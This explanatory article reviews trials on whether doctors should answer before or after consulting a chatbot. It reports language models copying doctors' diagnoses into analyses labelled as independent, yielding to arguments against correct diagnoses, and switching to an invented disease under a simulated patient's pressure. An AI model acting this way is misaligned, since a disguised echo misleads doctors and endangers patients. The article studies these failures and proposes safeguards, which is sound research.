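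Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user. It comes partly from training, because developers reward a model for answers that people rate highly, and people often rate agreement highly. As a result, the same model may give different advice about the same patient depending on whether the user or the model answers first.

### What a compliant adviser costs

In the 100-loan example, the officer and the AI disagree on 30 loans, and the AI is right on 20 of them. Suppose the AI is now a chatbot that reads the officer's first answer and adopts it in half of those disagreements, whoever is right. In the remaining disagreements, the officer still switches to right advice 60% of the time and to wrong advice 40% of the time.

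| | AI sees only the loan file | Chatbot also sees the officer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements the officer sees | 30 | 15 |
| Switches to right advice | 12 of 20 | 6 of 10 |
| Switches to wrong advice | 4 of 10 | 2 of 5 |
| Switch fraction | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Final decisions that match the advice | 86 | 93 |
| Final decisions that are right | 78 | 74 |

Without advice, the officer was right on 70 loans, so the chatbot's compliance halves the benefit of the advice, from eight loans to four. The switch fraction, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance don't change, so an assessor couldn't detect the loss from them. They measure only how the officer responds to the advice the chatbot gives.

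Showing the chatbot the officer's answer could also improve its advice. If the chatbot changed its answer only on the ten loans where the officer was right, the final decisions would be right on 82 loans. Whether the advice gets better or worse depends on how well the chatbot can distinguish a good first answer from a bad one, the same skill the officer needs when judging the chatbot's advice.

To measure the effect, an assessor also needs the model's answer when it is given only the case. This is easier to get than a person's unaided answer, because a model in a new session has no access to the earlier session unless the software supplies it.

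### Doctors with a customised GPT-4

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, had fifty doctors work through written cases. Half of the doctors could use a chatbot as they liked, and the other half had only the usual reference sources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median score was 76% with the chatbot and 74% without it, and that the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

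Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, reused those cases and the same scoring to test whether a more structured process would help. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case independently, then compare and criticise its own diagnoses and the doctor's in a table. Seventy doctors, nearly all specialists in internal medicine, had an hour to complete up to six cases.

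In the concurrent group, doctors pasted the case into the chat and read the AI's analysis before giving their own. In the sequential group, they first answered using ordinary reference sources, pasted the case and their answers into the chat, and then revised or kept what they had written.

Each case was worth 19 points, which doctors earned by naming up to three plausible diagnoses, giving evidence for and against each, choosing a final diagnosis and proposing next steps. A score of 75% therefore doesn't mean that a doctor diagnosed three patients in four correctly.

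| | Doctors | Cases | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential group, first answers | 43 | 146 | 75% | – |
| Sequential group, final decisions | 43 | 146 | 82% | 688 seconds |
| Concurrent group, final decisions | 27 | 108 | 85% | 631 seconds |
| AI alone | – | 30 | 87% | – |

Both groups did significantly better than the unaided first answers. The group given concurrent advice scored three points higher than the group given sequential advice, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 points lower to 7.6 points higher. Everett and colleagues planned the trial to detect a ten-point difference. Detecting a three-point difference with the same statistical power would take about 11 times as many cases, or roughly 2,500.

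The abstract gives the AI's score as 90%, which is apparently the median of 89.5% rounded up. The mean of 87% is better to compare with the doctors' scores, which are also means. Doctors with the AI did not score higher than the AI alone in either order, so the trial found no complementarity.

Everett and colleagues attribute the gains over the earlier trial to the customised system, because the AI alone scored about the same in both trials. But about a third of the doctors in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the newer one, which also began each session with a demonstration of how to paste the whole case into the chat. An ordinary chatbot might have produced much of the same improvement if every doctor had given it the whole case and read its answer.

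### The advantage on diagnosis and next steps

The final diagnosis and next steps make up only four of the 19 points, but they are the parts the patient would notice. On these four points, the concurrent group scored 8.9 percentage points higher than the sequential group (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16), or about a third of a point per case. The groups scored nearly the same on the other 15 points.

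This is the trial's best evidence that the order matters, but it isn't strong. The comparison was one of four secondary outcomes, and its p-value of 0.026 would not be significant after the usual correction for four tests. Everett and colleagues also compared the orders with a t-test, which treats the cases as independent although each doctor completed several. Their main analysis allowed for differences between doctors and between cases.

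The sequential group's answers before and after advice show how it changed individual cases. The score for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (8%). The paper reports 83 unchanged cases, but that makes a total of 147 when there were 146. The score fell by one point in 11 of the 12 cases and rose by one point in 23 of the 52. Differences in grading could explain some of these one-point changes, but are unlikely to explain the 29 cases where the score rose by more.

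The AI may also have made some of the concurrent group's cases go worse, but nobody can count them because that group gave no first answers. A hospital that cares about patients harmed by advice should therefore not treat the 8% as a disadvantage of the sequential order.

### What else differed between the groups

The unaided score of 75% comes from the sequential group alone. That group's gain of about seven points is measured on the same doctors and cases before and after advice. The concurrent group's gain of about ten points is measured against the sequential group's unaided score. If the concurrent group's doctors happened to be better diagnosticians, they would have had some of their advantage without the AI, but they gave no unaided answers that could show this.

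Random assignment should make such differences small, but it was less effective here than the number of doctors suggests, because the researchers assigned whole sessions of up to five people to one order or the other. The 71 participants may have involved as few as 15 random assignments, which also helps to explain why the groups had 43 and 27 doctors. Unequal group sizes don't favour either order, but they make the comparison less precise. The groups had similar shares of trainees and senior doctors, but 56% of the concurrent group came from one Boston hospital, against 35% of the sequential group.

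The doctors' first answers may also differ from the answers they would have given if no AI had been available. They knew they could revise each answer a few minutes later, so some may have tried less hard. If so, the true gain from the AI is smaller than seven points.

The groups differed in more than the order. The sequential group saw the table comparing the two sets of diagnoses straight after the AI's analysis, while the concurrent group could choose whether to see it. The AI also failed to produce the table in 10% of the sequential group's cases.

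Six doctors broke the protocol, all of them in the sequential group. Some pasted the case into the chat without their own answers, and others continued an old chat instead of starting a new one. Everett and colleagues rightly kept them in the main analysis, since hospital staff would make the same mistakes. Without these six, the average time in the sequential group rises from 688 to 723 seconds, and the 92-second gap between the orders becomes statistically significant. That second comparison is less reliable because it removes the sequential group's quick doctors who skipped steps but keeps similar doctors in the other group, whose instructions had fewer steps to skip.

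### When the AI anchors on the doctor

While running the sessions, the facilitator noticed that the AI's supposedly independent analysis often resembled what the doctor had just pasted in. The instructions had told the model to complete its own analysis before considering the doctor's. Everett and colleagues checked this afterwards in 58 randomly chosen cases, 29 from each group. They took the doctors' first answers from the sequential group and counted how often the AI's analysis of the same case, in each group, included every item:

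| | AI had seen the doctor's answers | AI had seen only the case |
|---|---|---|
| All three of the doctor's diagnoses in the AI's analysis | 48% | 3% |
| All of the doctor's next steps in the AI's analysis | 52% | 24% |

The right-hand column shows how much overlap to expect when the AI can't copy. The model there had never seen the answers, so any match is a coincidence or happened because the case suggests certain diagnoses to everyone. The gap in the first row, 14 of 29 cases against 1 of 29, is too large to be chance. But the 58 cases came from only two of the six patients, and the researchers used another model, GPT-4o, to decide whether two diagnoses meant the same thing.

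The trial didn't score the advice the AI gave after receiving the doctor's answers. The 87% score for the AI alone comes from the concurrent group, where the AI received only the case. We therefore don't know whether the sequential group received worse advice or the same advice with some of the doctor's diagnoses added.

For the same reason, the 8.9-point advantage has at least two possible explanations. Doctors who answered first may have stuck to their answers, as the radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' study seemed to, or they may have received advice that leaned towards their view. Separating the two would require a third group, in which doctors answer first but the AI doesn't receive their answers.

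### How much a doctor's answer changes the advice

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested the models without doctors present. They first ran GPT-4o 20 times on each of 67 first answers that doctors had given in the trial, covering all six patients. At least three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in 8.3% of the model's analyses when it was given only the case, and in 79.4% when it was also given the doctor's answer. So the anchoring was not limited to the two patients that Everett and colleagues sampled.

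They then tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They gave each model the case alone, with an expert's list of diagnoses and next steps, or with the kind of answer an inexperienced doctor might give, which omitted the right diagnosis and included some next steps that could harm the patient.

The expert's answer raised the share of analyses that included the right diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points. This is a weak test of whether the models reasoned better, because they could have copied the right diagnosis from the expert's list. The inexperienced doctor's answer lowered the share by an average of 5.4 points, and copying that answer could not have made the models look better. The share fell by 29.8 points for GPT-4o, the model closest to the one in the trial, and did not fall for Gemini 3 Pro with extended reasoning.

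The average fall of 5.4 points is smaller than one might expect from the amount of copying, because a model can add several of the doctor's wrong diagnoses to its list and still keep the right one. Keeping the right diagnosis is less useful if it moves down the list, and 13 of the 21 versions ranked it first significantly less often after seeing the inexperienced doctor's answer.

Lopez and colleagues call this copying content steering and distinguish it from sycophancy in the usual sense. When a chatbot writes "you're absolutely right", the doctor can see that it is agreeing, but a diagnosis copied into an analysis labelled as independent looks like a second opinion. The doctor may then become more confident in a mistake because the AI seems to have reached it separately.

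The same researchers also tested open argument. After a model had chosen a diagnosis, they argued for a different one, which was right if the model had been wrong and a plausible mistake if it had been right. As with people's switching, the share of wrong diagnoses corrected and the share of right ones kept add up to about 1 for a model that gives way blindly:

| | Gave up a wrong diagnosis for the right one | Gave up a right diagnosis for a wrong one | Sum |
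|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% | 1.03 |
| Qwen3 without reasoning | 94% | 75% | 1.19 |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86% | 46% | 1.41 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% | 1.2 |
| Qwen3 with reasoning | 12% | 7% | 1.05 |

GPT-4o gave way to almost every argument, so its agreement was no evidence that an argument was right. Letting GPT-5 reason for longer made it much harder to mislead but also much harder to correct, and by this measure it became worse at telling good arguments from bad. The sums are only a rough guide, because each column covers different cases and a model's own mistakes tend to be on the harder ones.

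The best style of argument also depends on the model. GPT-5 without reasoning gave up a correct diagnosis more often when the argument included supporting reasons (46%, against 17% when it didn't), while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so more often when the argument left them out (74%, against 43% when it included them).

A patient's opinion can also influence the model. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) put nine models in the doctor's role and had a simulated patient state false beliefs about the illness, some much further from the truth than others. In one example, a model started with the right diagnosis but switched within one turn to "Vorliera syndrome", a disease the researchers had invented. So even if the doctor keeps their answer out of the chat, case notes that repeat what the patient read online can still sway the model.

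### When the chatbot is wrong

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan that tested how a chatbot's mistakes affect diagnosis. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to check their output. Each then had 75 minutes for six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

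| | Error-free recommendations | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Leading diagnosis right | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages cover all six cases, including the three where both groups saw sound advice. If the errors lowered scores only in the cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about twice as large, at 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the leading diagnosis. The averages also include everyone in the group, whether or not they read the advice. NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial reports that about 70% consulted ChatGPT.

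The trial shows that wrong advice is much worse than right advice, even for trained doctors who are free to ignore it. It doesn't show that wrong advice is worse than none, because no group worked unaided. It also didn't compare orders, so we don't know whether giving their own answer first would have protected these doctors.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that a chatbot's confident prose is more misleading than a bare label, but found no study that tested this directly. Bare labels can mislead too. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that the review describes, radiologists saw only a suggested category for each mammogram, supposedly from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced.

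### Reading the summary or the evidence first

Chatbots also summarise long documents, and people can read either the summary or the documents first. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested both orders with Amazon product reviews. Its 278 participants imagined buying four products for a friend, including a camera and a dog leash. They read the seller's description of each product and rated it on a five-point scale. Half then read an AI summary of customer reviews followed by four actual reviews, and the other half read the actual reviews first. Everyone rated the product again after each step.

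The researchers wrote positive and negative versions of each summary by reversing its judgements, and paired them with either positive or negative reviews. In half the cases, therefore, the summary contradicted the reviews. According to the fitted model, a summary moved people's attitude in its own direction by the following amounts:

| | Summary read before the reviews | Summary read after the reviews |
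|---|---|---|
| Positive summary | 0.30 points | 0.16 points |
| Negative summary | 1.48 points | 0.62 points |
| Average | 0.89 points | 0.39 points |

The customer reviews had about the same influence in either position. Negative summaries may have moved people further partly because the sellers' descriptions had already made a good impression, so ratings had less room to rise than to fall.

Wang and colleagues interpret the difference as anchoring on the first source. Part of the difference may be sensible, because a summary adds little for people who have already read the reviews. That explanation is weaker when the summary contradicts the reviews. A real summary draws on far more than four reviews, so a shopper who ignores it after reading four may be giving too much weight to a small sample.

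Every participant had recorded a rating before reading the summary, including those who read the summary first. Yet the summary moved that group's ratings more than twice as far as it moved the ratings of people who had already read the reviews. The difference seems to have depended on whether participants had examined the evidence before the summary appeared. A doctor who types a quick guess from the patient's age and main complaint, then reads the AI's summary of the notes, has followed the sequential order but gained little independence from the summary.

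Participants were also poor at noticing the summary's influence. They ranked it as more helpful than the reviews in about 16% of cases, but it changed their ratings more than the reviews did in about 28%. Asking doctors whether a summary affected them would probably also miss some of its effect. In other respects, evidence from shoppers with nothing at stake is a weak guide to how doctors read patients' notes.

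### Independent answers, then a comparison

The order in which the person and the AI work need not be the order in which they see each other's answers. The best design on present evidence is to have both answer the case independently and compare the results afterwards:

1. The doctor reads the case and saves a first answer.
2. The software sends the case, without the doctor's answer, to the model in a new session and stores the result. It can do this while the doctor is still reading.
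3. The doctor sees both answers side by side, with the disagreements marked.
4. The doctor may discuss the case with the chatbot, while the model's original answer stays on the screen unchanged.
5. The doctor saves a final decision in a separate field.

Everett and colleagues' sequential process was meant to work like this, but it gave the model the case and the doctor's answer together, with an instruction to ignore the answer. Withholding the answer is more reliable. A doctor using an ordinary chatbot can write down a diagnosis, then paste in only the case and keep the diagnosis out of the chat until the AI has answered. The doctors in the trial who pasted only the case broke the protocol, but they probably got a more independent second opinion than those who followed it.

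The case description also needs care, because in practice the doctor often writes it, whereas in the trials the researchers did. A doctor who already suspects a blood clot in the lung may mention the long flight and leave out the fever. Sending the original notes and test results makes the model more likely to produce a diagnosis that differs from the doctor's, provided the software removes earlier doctors' conclusions where it can.

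The model may also start to favour the doctor's view during the comparison in the third step. Lopez and colleagues warn that combining the two sets of reasoning carries this risk however carefully they were kept apart beforehand. The model's original answer therefore stays on the screen so that, if the model drops a diagnosis during the discussion, the doctor can see the change and ask whether any new fact justified it.

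If the doctor has to share their reasoning with the chatbot from the start, for instance to get a critique of a treatment plan, it may help to say how uncertain that reasoning is. Lopez and colleagues added a statement to the inexperienced doctor's answers saying that the doctor was not confident. With this statement, the three models they tested listed the right diagnosis about as often as when they saw only the case, and the benefit of expert answers was not reduced. The statement was less reliable against the most dangerous suggestions, which GPT-5 continued to repeat.

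A hospital can also run the model many times and keep only the next steps that appear in more than half the runs. Across the models, this reduced the share of potentially fatal suggestions the AI repeated, from 32% to 5%. It also removed about a fifth of the helpful steps, and it takes more computing time.

Doctors take longer when they answer independently before seeing the AI's analysis. Everett and colleagues' sequential group took about a minute (9%) longer per case, though the difference was not statistically significant. For routine cases where a mistake is easy to correct, a clinic might reasonably save that minute and show the AI's answer at once. The AI would still produce its answer without the doctor's input, but the doctor would no longer form an independent judgment.

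### What nobody has tested

The recommendation to keep the two answers apart combines findings from separate experiments. Everett and colleagues showed that the AI copied from doctors, and Lopez and colleagues showed that copying can make its analysis worse. Neither study measured whether doctors make better decisions when the AI hasn't seen their answers. A trial could find out by comparing three groups:

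| | Doctor answers before seeing the AI's analysis | AI sees the doctor's answer before its analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Concurrent | No | No |
| Sequential, shared | Yes | Yes |
| Sequential, independent | Yes | No |

Comparing the last two groups would show the effect of the AI's anchoring, and comparing the first and last would show the effect of the doctor's first answer. Every doctor should also judge a few cases without the AI, so that each group has its own baseline. The researchers should include cases where the AI is wrong, because an AI that scores 87% gives doctors few chances to reject bad advice.

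Written cases also leave out much of a doctor's work. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies have used fixed text, and tests an AI that makes suggestions while a doctor is still questioning a simulated patient. In a live consultation, an early suggestion can change which questions the doctor asks, and so the evidence that both the doctor and the AI have. A first answer saved at the end of the consultation would therefore not be independent of the AI. Getting an independent answer might require the AI to withhold its suggestions until the doctor has finished taking the history, and it is unknown whether that would improve the diagnosis.
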